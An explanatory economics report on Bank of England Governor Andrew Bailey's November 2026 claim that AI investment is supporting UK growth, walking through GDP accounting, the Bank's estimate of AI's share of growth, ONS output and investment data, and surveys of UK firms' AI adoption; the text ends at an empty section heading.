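# Andrew Bailey's November 2026 claim that AI investment is already helping the UK economy

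## What did Andrew Bailey say in Zurich about AI and the UK economy?

In a lecture at the University of Zurich on 9 November 2026, Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, said that investment in artificial intelligence (AI) was helping UK economic activity to hold up better than expected, notably in business services. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026), he did not estimate the amount of investment or its contribution to growth.

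The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, sets the interest rate that most other UK borrowing costs follow. Lenders, bond traders and ministers study its Governor's comments on the economy for clues about interest rates. This is largely why a remark about AI in a Swiss university lecture appeared in the British financial press the same evening.

The Swiss Institute of International Studies (SIAF, from its German initials) hosted the lecture. Its announcement, *Andrew Bailey*, described a talk on central bank independence and the challenges of the current environment, and did not mention AI. The Bank of England titled the text "Central Bank independence in today's world" and, according to the time stamp in its *Speeches* feed, put it online five minutes before the lecture was due to start.

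### The Bank, its committee and its interest rate

In 1997 the government gave the Bank operational independence over monetary policy, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). This means ministers choose the goal, which is inflation of 2% a year, and the Bank decides how to reach it. Inflation has averaged 2.5% since 1997, compared with 7.3% over the three decades before, although it has been above the target for most of the last five years.

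The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which has nine members and is chaired by the Governor, votes on Bank Rate, the Bank's main interest rate, which it pays commercial banks on the money they keep with it. When Bank Rate goes up, mortgages and business loans cost more, households and firms spend less, and companies find it harder to raise prices. Output also weakens and there are fewer jobs. Bailey's *Report to the Treasury Committee* (2026) described this trade-off as it stood in February: domestic inflation was stubborn, but growth was subdued and the labour market was weakening. By November the MPC had given priority to reducing inflation and raised Bank Rate to 4%. Paleja's *Economy in brief* (2026), written for the CBI, a business lobby group, discusses that decision.

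The Bank publishes its view of the economy, with forecasts for growth and inflation, in the quarterly Monetary Policy Report. The November 2026 edition came out four days before the Zurich lecture. It contains an estimate of AI's share of recent growth, which was not in the lecture.

Bailey's remarks also rely on three economic terms. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a given period, minus the inputs firms buy from one another. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Potential output is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. An economy can produce more than this for a while if staff work overtime and firms delay repairing machines, but wages and prices then start to rise. Central bankers use "sustainable growth" to mean growth in potential output.

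GDP and productivity are easy to run together, and a simple identity keeps them apart:

GDP = hours worked × output per hour

For small changes, GDP growth is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in output per hour. If hours rise by 0.8% and output per hour by 0.4%, GDP grows by about 1.2%. An economy can therefore grow just because people work more hours, even if output per hour doesn't rise.

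### What AI investment does to GDP

Statisticians can also add GDP up from the spending side:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

This is the version that matters for Bailey's remark about the present. The economist Allas (2026), in *AI and growth*, explains that building data centres and writing software creates demand now and adds to future capacity. Suppose a British insurer pays £10 million for an AI system, of which £6 million buys servers from abroad and £4 million goes to British engineers and consultants. Investment rises by £10 million and imports by £6 million, so GDP rises by £4 million, even if the system turns out to be useless.

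So the claim that AI investment is supporting activity can be true even if AI itself achieves very little, as long as firms are spending on it and enough of the money stays in Britain.

Business services is a plausible place to look for an effect from AI. The sector includes consultants, lawyers, accountants, IT contractors and advertising agencies. AI could be helping these firms in two ways. Clients may be hiring them to plan and install AI systems, which economists call upstream activity, or the firms may be using AI themselves to do more work with the same staff. The sector's output rises in both cases, but AI makes people more productive at their ordinary work only in the second. Bailey spoke of AI *investment* supporting activity, which fits the upstream explanation better, though his reported words are also consistent with the other.

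"Better than expected" compares the economy with a forecast, and an economy can beat a gloomy forecast while still growing slowly. Bailey also did not give AI all the credit. In EconoTimes' account, AI investment is "helping explain" the resilience, so consumers, public spending and overly pessimistic forecasts may also be part of the explanation.

Press accounts of the lecture contain little evidence for Bailey's claim. The only sector they name on investment is business services. They report no figure from Bailey for how many UK firms have adopted AI, and no measured gain in output per hour. He may have been relying on the Monetary Policy Report, which his audience could look up. Eight days before the lecture, Allas judged that official statistics showed some signs of a role for AI in the recent recovery of UK investment but did not confirm it.

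### Productivity later, and investors who may be disappointed

Bailey also spoke in Zurich about future productivity growth. EconoTimes reported that he thought AI, along with robotics and digital technology, could make productivity grow faster and so let many countries sustain faster economic growth. This is a much larger claim than the one about activity, because a surge of spending lifts GDP only while it lasts, whereas faster productivity growth compounds. An extra half a percentage point a year leaves an economy about 5% larger after a decade. The claim is also less specific, since it has no date, covers two other kinds of technology besides AI, and concerns many countries, not just the UK.

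He then said that markets might overestimate the returns on AI even if the technology proves useful, and might price competing companies as though all of them will win. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) also reports his concern that a loss of public trust in AI could lower asset values until companies and authorities deal with its causes. Returns could also be as good as investors hope but arrive late, and he gave electricity as an example. He used Netscape, which dominated web browsing in the 1990s before Microsoft overtook it, to illustrate the danger of backing the wrong company. He did not go as far as saying that a bubble exists, remarking that "bubble spotting is an imprecise science".

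Spending on AI can raise GDP this year, and AI can make firms more productive in the 2030s, even if people who bought AI shares in 2026 lose money in between.

Headlines covered only one of these points, and some changed it. Investment Week's *BoE's Bailey* (2026) kept the word "investment" in its headline, but its opening line reported Bailey as saying that AI "is already starting to benefit the UK economy". A reader could easily take that to mean that AI is already making British firms work better, an effect Bailey placed in the future. City AM's *Bailey warns AI may not ‘live up’ to market expectations* (Alencar, 2026) opened with a warning that AI itself might fall short, but in the passage it later quoted, Bailey said only that "the timing may not live up to market expectations". EconoTimes published two articles on the lecture within half an hour of each other, one headlined on the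 help to UK activity and the other on the risk to financial stability.

### Why AI came up in a lecture about central banks

The lecture's wider subject was the one in its title, central bank independence, although Alencar described it as focused on the threat AI poses to financial stability, which fits the passage he was reporting. Central bank independence means leaving interest rates to officials who do not have to win the next election. The usual argument for it is that a government facing voters will be tempted to keep borrowing cheap, enjoy the growth, and leave the inflation for later. Bailey had been working on the theme all year. In April, his *Central bank independence* (2026) traced the modern form of the idea to the high inflation of the 1970s and called the concept incomplete. In September, his *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026) argued that central banks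 exist to protect stable money and a resilient financial system, and that they need more than technical expertise to justify their authority. The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the Bank's independence later that month.

Economic shocks connect AI to this. Central banks are best equipped to handle demand shocks. If people spend too much, prices and output rise together, and a higher interest rate restrains both. Supply shocks are harder to handle. When a war cuts off oil or gas, firms' costs jump, so prices rise while output falls. Raising interest rates then reduces inflation but deepens the slump, while cutting them eases the slump but adds to inflation. Whatever the bank does, some people have good reason to be angry with it. Bailey said in Zurich that the conflicts in Europe and the Middle East had produced supply shocks, and that difficult conditions strengthened the case for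 independent central banks, provided they serve and answer to the whole population.

He presented AI as a possible supply shock in the opposite direction. If firms can make more with the same workers and machines, output can rise without the same pressure on prices, and the choice facing a central bank becomes easier. A Governor therefore has reason to hope for productivity gains in particular. Spending on AI does not help in the same way, at least at first, because it adds to demand, including for electricians, engineers and power, until the new capacity comes into use.

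The warning about investors belonged to a different part of the lecture, on financial regulation. Bailey said that fading memories of the 2008 financial crisis were adding to pressure to loosen the rules introduced after it. He conceded that Britain's regulations were imperfect, but credited the post-crisis reforms with helping the financial system through recent shocks. He also said that the most advanced AI models had increased the threat of cyberattacks, and he called for testing of models before and after release and for better reporting of incidents. At the end of September, he had already urged governments to step up pre-launch testing, as Lyon (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*.

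### How his view developed

In a March 2025 lecture at Leicester University, Bailey said that Britain's long-term growth rate had collapsed and that it would take a technological breakthrough such as AI to counter this (BNN Bloomberg, *Britain needs AI to break out of slow growth trap, Bailey says*, 2025). He pointed to the steam engine and the computer as inventions that had raised growth before.

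Bailey was an economic historian before he joined the Bank in 1985, and in nearly everything he has said about AI, he compares it with past inventions that he calls general-purpose technologies. He gave his fullest definition of the term in May 2026, at a dinner of Sheffield's cutlery trade. *Can AI make cutlery?* (2026) defines a general-purpose technology as one that applies across the whole economy, improves over time and makes further inventions possible in many industries. Bailey said steel does not qualify because it is a product, however widely people use it. His examples were steam, the internal combustion engine, chemistry, electricity, and computing together with the internet. He thinks AI is likely to be next, but he added that the gains depend on complementary innovation and may take time, and that the effects on jobs are uncertain.

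Bailey's favourite example of the delay is electricity. In *Global economic outlook panel* (2025), he put the lag between Edison's work and its economic benefits at roughly 40 years. Historians usually attribute the lag to factory layout. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same layout, which saved little. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the floor around the flow of work, which also required new buildings and habits. If AI follows the same course, investment could be heavy for years while productivity stays flat. Bailey said in Zurich that the world may move faster now.

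In November 2025, after the MPC had left interest rates on hold, Bailey said AI could be "the next big mover in terms of productivity", and Reuters' *BoE's Bailey* (2025) reported that he saw little uncertainty about its potential. He was uncertain about the returns, and thought a bubble in AI shares was possible. Both parts of his later Zurich argument about the future are therefore at least a year old. In *The world today* (2026), delivered at a conference in Saudi Arabia in February 2026, he called the world economy remarkably resilient in the face of policy uncertainty and said that productivity growth arrives in waves with each general-purpose technology.

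Bailey's claim about AI's present effect came later. On 16 October 2026, during the autumn meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, Central Banking's *Little evidence of second-round inflation in UK* (2026) reported Bailey as saying that the UK economy had been more resilient than expected, "amid signs of AI investment". That wording is the journalists' summary, and "amid" does not mean that AI investment caused the resilience. In Zurich three and a half weeks later, Bailey described the link as causal and named a sector.

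Bailey remained as cautious about markets even as he grew more confident about economic activity. At the start of October he said of the AI boom that "not everybody always wins" (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*), and he made the same point in Zurich with the Netscape example. Nine days after Zurich he spoke about growth again, this time in the UK's regions, to the Institute of Economic Development in London. His position on productivity has barely changed since Leicester. He has become surer that AI is the right technology to hope for, but he still expects its effect on output per hour to come in the future.

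## How much has AI spending added to UK growth in 2026?

Bank of England staff estimated in the November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* that new AI-related activity made up just under a fifth of UK growth since the start of the year. The economy grew by about 1.8% over the first three quarters, so AI contributed roughly a third of a percentage point. Bailey did not include the staff estimate in his lecture.

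That is a lot for one technology, given that quarterly growth in the second half of 2025 was only 0.2% and then zero. Other causes still account for more than four-fifths of the growth. The estimate is rough because it comes from three industries that do plenty of work unrelated to AI, and the Bank had to judge how fast they would have grown anyway.

### What a data centre adds to GDP

Suppose a company builds a data centre in Britain for £100 million, spending £70 million on chips and servers from abroad and £30 million on British builders, electricians and engineers. Only the £30 million spent in Britain adds to GDP.

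The £100 million of investment includes the cost of foreign servers. Statisticians subtract this import cost because the servers weren't made in Britain, not because they harm the economy.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, also calculates GDP in two other ways, and the data centre adds £30 million in both. The first adds up firms' output, minus what they buy from one another. If the builders and electricians use only British materials, they and their British suppliers produce £30 million on this measure. The second adds up incomes, and the same £30 million becomes wages or profits.

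In its bulletin of 12 November, ONS (2026) says it averages the three measures of GDP, except in the latest two quarters, when it relies mainly on output because more output data is available. For most of 2026, there is therefore better evidence on what industries produced than on who spent the money. Adding output and spending together would be a mistake because, when a bank pays a British consultancy for an AI system, the same money counts as both the bank's investment and the consultancy's output.

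GDP growth depends on how much spending changes from one year to the next. If the company builds an identical data centre the following year, the second one also adds £30 million to that year's GDP, but GDP is no higher than it was the year before. AI spending therefore adds to growth only while it is rising. If it stays flat, even at a high level, it adds nothing to growth, and if it falls, it reduces growth.

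Software counts as investment if a firm expects to use it for years, even if its own staff write it, but a monthly subscription to an AI model is a running cost, like electricity. If a London law firm subscribes to an American model, UK imports rise while investment stays the same, so GDP falls slightly unless the lawyers produce more as a result. Firms could adopt AI quickly through subscriptions and add very little to measured spending.

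Official growth figures also leave out price rises. The Bank reports that demand for AI-related products such as memory chips has pushed up export prices, particularly in China and the advanced Asian economies. A British firm that pays a fifth more for the same servers has not increased its investment in real terms.

Announced sums are a poor guide to how much AI spending has added to growth. The ONS records investment as builders do the work and equipment arrives, which can be years after the announcement. If companies promise £10 billion of data centres over five years, that is £2 billion a year. If 70% of that goes on imported equipment, £600 million a year is spent in Britain, or about 0.02% of the UK's annual GDP of roughly £3 trillion. An announced total may also include land purchases, which don't add to GDP, and some projects wait years for a grid connection or never go ahead.

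### How the Bank reached its estimate

Official statistics sort firms into industries by what they mainly sell, using the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC), which does not list AI as an industry. In Box C of the report, on the economy's recent resilience, Bank staff therefore used a proxy, the combined output of three industries in which AI suppliers tend to be found.

| Industry | AI work it includes | Other work it includes |
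|---|---|---|
| Publishing (SIC 58) | Developing AI agents and application software | Books, newspapers, computer games |
| Computer programming and consultancy (SIC 62) | Advising on AI models and systems | Payroll software, bank IT, technical support |
| Information services (SIC 63) | AI data processing and data-centre services | Web hosting, news agencies |

The Bank acknowledges that not all of this output is AI. Some of the growth may also continue the technology sector's longer-run expansion, which began well before companies were buying AI agents. Staff therefore adjusted for that trend and treated the remaining growth as "novel AI-related activity". The simplest version of the sum would be:

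AI's share of growth = weight × (actual growth − trend growth) ÷ GDP growth

Here "weight" is the three industries' share of the economy, and both growth rates in brackets are for those industries. The Bank does not explain how it calculated the trend or which years it used, and the result is sensitive to both. In another invented example, the three industries make up 6% of the economy and grow by 9% while GDP grows by 1.8%. With a trend of 3.5%, AI adds 0.33 percentage points to GDP growth, or 18% of the total. A trend of 5% would lower that share to 13%, and a trend of 2% would raise it to 23%.

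The method also attributes everything above the trend to AI. Companies may have bought more computing services for other reasons, such as defending against hackers or restarting projects postponed in 2025. ONS found that many of the businesses with the largest increases in turnover work in AI and cloud computing, which gives some support to the Bank's reading. But cloud computing also includes ordinary storage and office software, and ONS says its data collection methods make the exact effect difficult to measure.

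Other errors make the estimate too low. The proxy leaves out the builders who put up data centres, the engineers who connect them to the grid, and the lawyers and management consultants who advise on AI. If the trend includes some AI work from earlier years, subtracting the trend removes that work too.

A less obvious problem probably makes the estimate too high. ONS does not yet have full figures for what firms bought from other firms in 2025 and 2026, so it uses turnover as a guide to output and assumes that each industry's purchases are the same share of output as in 2024. Suppose a consultancy had a turnover of £100 million in 2024 and bought £40 million of goods and services, leaving £60 million of value added. By 2026 its turnover is £120 million, but its purchases are £55 million because it now pays an American developer for the AI models it installs. Its value added has risen by 8%,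 to £65 million. Using the 2024 ratio, ONS would estimate it at £72 million, a rise of 20%.

Nobody knows how many British firms fit this description, but reselling foreign AI is an obvious way for a consultancy to grow quickly. Trade figures won't settle the question soon, because about half of the data on services trade comes from a survey of international trade in services. Until early 2027, ONS is using forecasts instead of that survey in its first estimate for each quarter.

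### Why the Bank calls the gain "upstream"

The Bank judges that AI's contribution so far comes from developing and installing the technology, not from wider gains among the firms that adopt it. The proxy covers only industries that supply AI, so it could hardly have shown gains elsewhere. If an insurer's staff used AI to settle twice as many claims, the improvement would show up in insurance, which the Bank did not count. Elsewhere in the report, firms say that AI has raised their productivity only slightly so far, which is better support for the Bank's judgement.

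Programmers use AI heavily as well as selling it, and the Bank's proxy cannot separate new orders from programmers getting more work done.

The proxy is also broader than AI *investment*, the term Bailey used. When a British software firm sells an AI tool to a customer in Texas, the sale adds to the three industries' output, but it is an export, not investment by a British company. The ONS attributes the third quarter's growth in services exports mainly to financial and other business services. This suggests that most of the extra computing work went to British customers, although the missing trade survey makes the evidence weak.

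The Bank concludes that the roll-out of AI has so far mainly boosted demand. *转型中的央行* (亓, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Donald Kohn, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, made a similar point in October at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai. He said that AI's expansion affects demand first and supply later, and so adds to inflationary pressure. In Britain, investors discussed with MPC members on 18 November whether AI-related activity could add to inflation and how long the growth might last, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Group Weighs Energy Shock and Financial Risks* (2026).

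### A third of a percentage point

The ONS's first estimate of third-quarter growth, published a week after the Monetary Policy Report, was 0.7%, which matched the Bank's projection. The Bank's share can therefore be converted into percentage points for all three quarters. The table uses 19% for "just under a fifth" and applies it to every quarter, although the Bank gave only one figure for the whole period and its monthly data ended in August.

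| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth (ONS) | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| AI's part, in percentage points | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Growth the Bank forecast in July | – | 0.3% | 0.1% | – |

In an economy of roughly £3 trillion, 0.34% is about £10 billion a year. Without it, growth over the three quarters would have been about 1.5%.

Bailey's claim, though, was about an economy doing better than expected. Over the second and third quarters, the economy grew by 0.8 percentage points more than the Bank had forecast in July. AI contributed about 0.23 points to growth in those quarters. Even if the July forecast had assumed no growth in AI, which is unlikely, AI would account for less than a third of the difference.

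The Bank has raised its forecast by even more since April, when war in the Middle East had recently pushed up energy prices. It now expects GDP at the end of 2026 to be about 2.2% higher than a year earlier, over a percentage point more than in its April scenarios. A fifth of 2.2% is 0.44 points, so AI accounts for at most a little over two-fifths of that increase in the forecast. The true figure is lower because the Bank must have expected some of the technology sector's growth.

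All these numbers could change. Since 2000, ONS has revised its estimate of a quarter's growth by an average of 0.27 percentage points, up or down, between first publication and the final version three years later. That is more than twice AI's estimated contribution in a typical quarter of 2026. ONS first estimated growth in the second quarter of 2025 at 0.3% and now puts it at zero. It has raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 0.4% to 0.5%. If later data cut the growth of computing firms, AI's contribution will shrink. Cuts to the growth of restaurants or car dealers would raise AI's share of total growth without changing its contribution.

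### Output supports the claim better than investment does

The output figures fit the Bank's account well. Computer programming and consultancy grew by 4.4% in the third quarter, and the ONS calls it the largest driver of GDP growth across 2026. Xinhua's *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3* (2026) reports that Grant Fitzner, the ONS's chief economist, said this was the industry's fastest growth in three years and that AI-linked businesses had helped. The wider information and communication sector, which includes all three of the Bank's industries, grew by 2.1%.

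Bailey was also right to point to business services. The Bank calculates that services sold mainly to other businesses contributed 0.4 percentage points of the 0.5% growth in the second quarter, and 0.6 points of the 0.7% growth in the three months to August. But AI cannot account for most of this. If AI supplied a fifth of total growth, it added little more than 0.1 points in either period. Rental and leasing grew by 6.6% in the third quarter, faster than computer programming. Fitzner also mentioned car leasing, accountancy and employment agencies.

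Business investment gives weaker support. When the Bank wrote its report, investment had risen by 3% in the first quarter and 1.8% in the second, its fastest growth over two quarters since 2022. Investment by information and communication firms had grown strongly. Businesses were telling the Bank's regional staff, its Agents, that AI-related spending was behind some of the increase, although utilities accounted for part of it too. The Bank expected a further rise of around 1% in the third quarter, but the ONS's first estimate was 0.4%.

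Investment slowed sharply in the same quarter in which computer programming had its strongest growth for three years. Clients may have paid for AI as a running cost rather than as investment, or the early estimates of investment, programming output or both may be wrong. The slowdown is hard to reconcile with AI investment that simply keeps speeding up.

Part of the growth earlier in the year was also a recovery from a fall in late 2025. Business investment in the third quarter was more than 5% higher than at the end of 2025 but only 3.0% higher than a year before, so it must have fallen by about 2% in the last quarter of 2025. ONS attributed that fall mainly to transport and to "ICT and other machinery and equipment", the category that includes servers. One quarter earlier, ONS had found that the same category, together with intellectual property such as software and research, contributed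 most to a rise in business investment, so this spending swings too much to be a good indicator of a technology boom.

Another drawback of the category is that it combines servers with machine tools and other factory equipment. The Manufacturing Technologies Association, a trade body, reported in *uk business investment 1st quarter 2026* that the category made up 26.8% of business investment that quarter, the highest share since early 2023. The association thought AI infrastructure was probably one reason. But the share must have been at least as high in early 2023, only a few months after ChatGPT came out, when few British companies can have been buying equipment for AI.

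Revisions are a problem here too. In a later summary of official figures, MTA reported that business investment grew by 0.9% in the first quarter of 2026. By November, the ONS had revised that figure to 3%, which the Bank used.

A rough calculation still suggests that the Bank's estimate is about the right size. Business investment is around a tenth of UK GDP, so its rise of nearly 5% in the first half of the year added about 0.5 percentage points to GDP before subtracting imports. Suppose AI accounted for half of that rise, and half of the AI money went abroad. AI investment would then have added a little over 0.1 points, compared with the 0.2 points that the Bank's share implies for the same six months. Both halves are guesses, but AI would have to account for more than the entire rise in business investment for its contribution through investment alone to be several times the Bank's estimate.

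The third-quarter spending figures can't show how much AI spending added to growth. Investment across the whole economy, including government and housing, rose by 1.7%, but that figure includes £1 billion that the ONS added to bring its different measures of GDP into line. That adjustment is about as large as a fifth of the quarter's GDP growth.

### No sign of a building boom

Construction output fell by 0.7% in the third quarter and was 1.7% lower than a year earlier. If data centres were being built fast enough to move the national figures, some of the effect should appear there. New building work fell by 1.6%, mainly because private housebuilding dropped by 4.7%.

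The total may hide growth in data centres, since the ONS bulletin does not give a separate figure for them. Business investment in buildings and other structures rose at the end of 2025, while spending on machinery fell. The buildings and structures category includes data centres, but also offices, warehouses and power stations. Any growth in data-centre work was too small to make up for the fall in housebuilding.

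The AI investment visible in Britain's figures so far is mostly spending on programmers and consultants, rather than the enormous buildings full of chips that the term brings to mind in the United States. Programmers' and consultants' pay stays largely in the country and so counts in full towards GDP. Their work is also less conspicuous than a construction site, which may be one reason the effect surprised forecasters.

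Imports of goods rose by 1.6% in the third quarter, mainly because of chemicals and machinery and transport equipment. The latter category would include servers, along with cars and aircraft. The Bank's proxy does not capture the output of British manufacturers of computer, electronic and optical products, which rose by 4.6% and made the largest contribution to manufacturing growth. ONS does not link this increase to AI, although demand for computing equipment was strong worldwide.

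### Other reasons the economy held up

The Bank gives several explanations for the economy's resilience, and AI is only one of them.

GDP in Britain's trading partners was 2.3% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, 0.4 percentage points above the Bank's July forecast. This stronger foreign demand helped British exporters and manufacturers. Export volumes in the third quarter were 5.0% higher than a year before.

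Some of that foreign demand also came from AI. The Bank mentions AI investment in the United States and exports of AI equipment from Asia, alongside European spending on defence and infrastructure. Klaas Knot, the former head of the Dutch central bank, said at the Bund Summit that European trade had beaten expectations this year because European companies supply the global AI industry, 亓 reports. If a British firm sells instruments to a chip factory in Taiwan, AI has raised UK GDP, but the Bank's "just under a fifth" doesn't include that sale. Bailey could fairly count this as help from AI, although the investment is abroad.

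Domestic factors must have contributed to UK growth alongside world demand, because Britain's neighbours faced much the same conditions and did worse. ONS's international figures imply that Germany grew by about 0.9% over the first three quarters of 2026 and Italy by 0.5%, while France shrank by 0.3%. The UK grew by 1.8%, closer to the United States' 2.0%. Subtracting the AI contribution would still leave UK growth above that of Germany, Italy and France.

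Household spending is a likely source of growth. Households' real incomes rose somewhat in the first half of the year, and they also saved less. The Bank expects the share of income that households save to fall by a little over 2 percentage points during 2026. In a survey for the Bank, most people who were spending more said they had put less aside or drawn on their savings. Many were presumably paying higher prices rather than living better, but the money still supported shops and service firms.

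The third-quarter figures strengthened this explanation. Household spending rose by 0.6%, above the Bank's projection of 0.4%, while business investment fell short. Household spending is around three-fifths of the economy, so this rise added over a third of a percentage point to growth before subtracting imports. The Bank estimates that AI added about the same amount over three quarters.

Energy prices have also done less damage so far than many people feared. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, households and firms were better at cutting their energy use than forecasters had assumed, and the Bank has since changed its models to reflect this. More companies now have fixed-price contracts or have hedged, meaning they have paid for protection against price rises. These contracts will run out, however, so some of the damage may only have been delayed.

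The Bank thinks interest rates may also explain some of the growth. It raised them steeply between late 2021 and 2023, and if the effect of those increases faded faster than expected, the economy would have picked up even without AI. Firms also seem to have finished adjusting to an earlier rise in employers' national insurance, a tax on wages, and this year's increase in the minimum wage was smaller. Both would have made companies less reluctant to hire.

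The economy may also be weaker than the official figures suggest. A Bank model based on business surveys pointed to growth of only 0.2% in the third quarter, and the ONS may eventually revise its estimate down, as it did for the second quarter of 2025. Alternatively, the surveys may be missing very fast growth at a small number of companies, because many ask only whether business is better or worse. That would fit the AI explanation. Xinhua reports that Stuart Morrison of the British Chambers of Commerce warned of "an emerging two-speed economy", in which a few larger firms and sectors invest while most small firms do not. Alpesh Paleja of the CBI also found activity more subdued outside information and communications and professional services.

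The Bank does not think this year's growth was a fluke. It continued into the summer, even though GDP in recent years has tended to rise quickly in the first half of the year and slow in the second. That pattern had made some of this year's strength look temporary. The growth also came mainly from private companies, whereas public services had supplied more of the growth between 2022 and 2025.

### Frenkel's warning

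Jacob Frenkel, a former governor of the Bank of Israel, advised caution at the Bund Summit about crediting AI for good economic news until economists understand how it produces the effect. He said the world economy had done better than people feared despite two years of widespread signs of fragility and danger, and that AI had become the usual explanation whenever a forecast failed.

Frenkel was talking about the world economy, and the Bank's work on Britain partly answers his objection. The Bank identifies the industries involved, describes a mechanism and attributes a minority of the growth to AI. The ONS used reports from individual businesses, which are better evidence than a forecast error, and found AI and cloud companies among the fastest-growing firms.

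His criticism does apply to how the Bank calculated its number. Staff estimated how fast three industries would normally grow and attributed any growth above that to AI, so the number also includes any extra growth that had other causes. The Bank gives no comparable share for lower saving, stronger foreign demand or the fading effect of earlier interest rate rises, so there is no way to tell whether AI mattered more than any of them.

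## How widely do UK firms use AI, and has it changed hiring?

About a third of UK businesses use AI, according to two official surveys from 2026, and most of those use it lightly. Firms report that AI has had almost no effect so far on how many people they employ. Some are hiring less because of AI, but higher labour costs and the end of post-pandemic labour hoarding probably explain more of the weakness in recruitment.

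These firms buy from the programmers and consultants whose output the Bank counted in its growth estimate. If they find little use for what they have bought, they could stop buying.

### Why the surveys disagree

In the second half of June 2026, 35% of UK firms with ten or more staff used AI, up from 12% in September 2023, according to the ONS's Business Insights and Conditions Survey. The ONS shows firms a list of AI technologies and counts a firm as a user if it has any of them. It reports 38,637 responses, a response rate of 26.7%.

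A government telephone survey produced a similar result. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) is based on interviews with 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 32% of businesses use AI, double the 16% of a year earlier. Technopolis Group, a research firm that worked on the 2025 survey, describes that 16% as firms using at least one AI technology.

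The Decision Maker Panel, the Bank's regular survey of company executives, gives a rate about twice as high. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the UK, the United States, Germany and Australia, which found that 69% of the firms were actively using AI. The ONS quotes the paper's UK figure as 71%.

Business groups have published figures between and below these. In March, IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reported a British Chambers of Commerce figure of 54%. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* gives 21%, from a survey published this year by the small-business network Enterprise Nation.

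| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS business survey | June 2026 | Firms with 10 or more staff | Any listed AI technology | 35% |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | January–April 2026 | 3,503 businesses, by phone | Any AI technology | 32% |
| Decision Maker Panel (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published February 2026 | Senior executives | Any AI technology | 71% |
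| British Chambers of Commerce (IT Brief UK) | Published March 2026 | Firms, 94% of them small or mid-sized | Active use | 54% |
| Enterprise Nation | May 2026 | 1,320 firms with under 250 staff, online | Regular use | 21% |
| ONS survey of individuals | May–June 2026 | Employees and the self-employed | Use for work or education | 55% |

Firm size explains part of the spread. In the ONS survey, 28% of businesses with fewer than ten staff use AI, against 49% of those with 250 or more. Most British businesses are very small, so a survey that covers all sizes will produce a lower rate than one that overrepresents large companies. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because even the largest firms in the ONS survey are 22 percentage points below the panel's 71%.

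The ONS thinks the rest depends partly on who answers and what they have in mind. An executive who knows that the marketing department has bought an image generator may say the company uses AI, while someone thinking about its main operations may say it doesn't. The ONS survey also leaves out finance and insurance, where Technopolis Group found relatively high use in 2025.

The lowest figure is for regular use. Only 6% of the small firms in Enterprise Nation's survey had made AI part of daily work across the business.

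Surveys of workers count a clerk who drafts letters with a free chatbot as an AI user, even if the employer has never bought any AI. The ONS's 55% also includes people using AI to study. Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which the ONS cites, puts use among UK workers at about 36%, higher than in France, Germany or Italy but below the 43% in the United States.

The ONS business survey is the best guide to the trend because it has measured AI use in the same way since 2023. It shows that adoption nearly tripled in under three years.

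### Is business services ahead?

Information and communication firms use AI most, at 58% in the ONS survey. Private education providers are also near the top. Use is much lower in construction, at 13%. In the government survey, real estate came second, at 45%.

Whether the sector Bailey referred to is ahead depends on how it is defined. IT contractors do much of their work for other businesses, but the ONS counts them in information and communication, the leading industry. There is less evidence about lawyers, accountants and consultants. Technopolis Group listed business services among the stronger adopters in 2025, particularly its larger and mid-sized firms. Real estate ranked second in 2026, so business services either ranked first or had an adoption rate of at most 45%. Business services is probably above average, but computing firms clearly lead.

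Professional, scientific and technical firms, which include lawyers and accountants, mostly buy AI software or ready-made AI services. Administrative and support firms, such as cleaning contractors and employment agencies, most often use free tools. Free tools add nothing to investment or to AI suppliers' sales, so some business services firms can adopt AI without adding to the spending Bailey described.

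### Plenty of users, little use

Close to 60% of firms using AI told the ONS that they use it to improve their operations. Far fewer use it to develop new products or enter new markets, although small firms do this more than large ones. Among businesses with fewer than ten staff, 31% use it to provide products or services, or to tailor them to customers.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the most common type of AI in use. In June, 18% of firms with ten or more staff used them, and 16% used AI to create images or other visual content. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, was used to process data by 12%. Only 2% used AI in robotics.

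The average AI-using firm uses 1.6 of the listed technologies, up from 1.4 in 2023. This is a crude measure of how heavily firms use AI, since a law firm may need only a language model and use it all day. In June, the ONS therefore began asking how extensively firms use AI, and only 10% of users with ten or more staff answered "extensively". Since 35% of firms use AI at all, fewer than one firm in 25 uses it extensively.

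Among firms that use AI, 17% of very small firms use it extensively, compared with 9% of firms with 250 or more staff. If a sole trader uses a chatbot every morning, the firm's entire workforce uses AI. A company with 5,000 staff may have hundreds of heavy users and still describe its use as limited, and many large firms told the ONS that they did not know.

More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI regularly, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week.

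Around 18% of businesses with 100 to 249 staff said a lack of expertise had prevented or delayed AI adoption. Yet 41% of firms with ten or more staff reported no barriers, so many could presumably do more with AI if they saw a reason to. Only 11% had given AI training to more than half their workforce.

### The "ambition gap"

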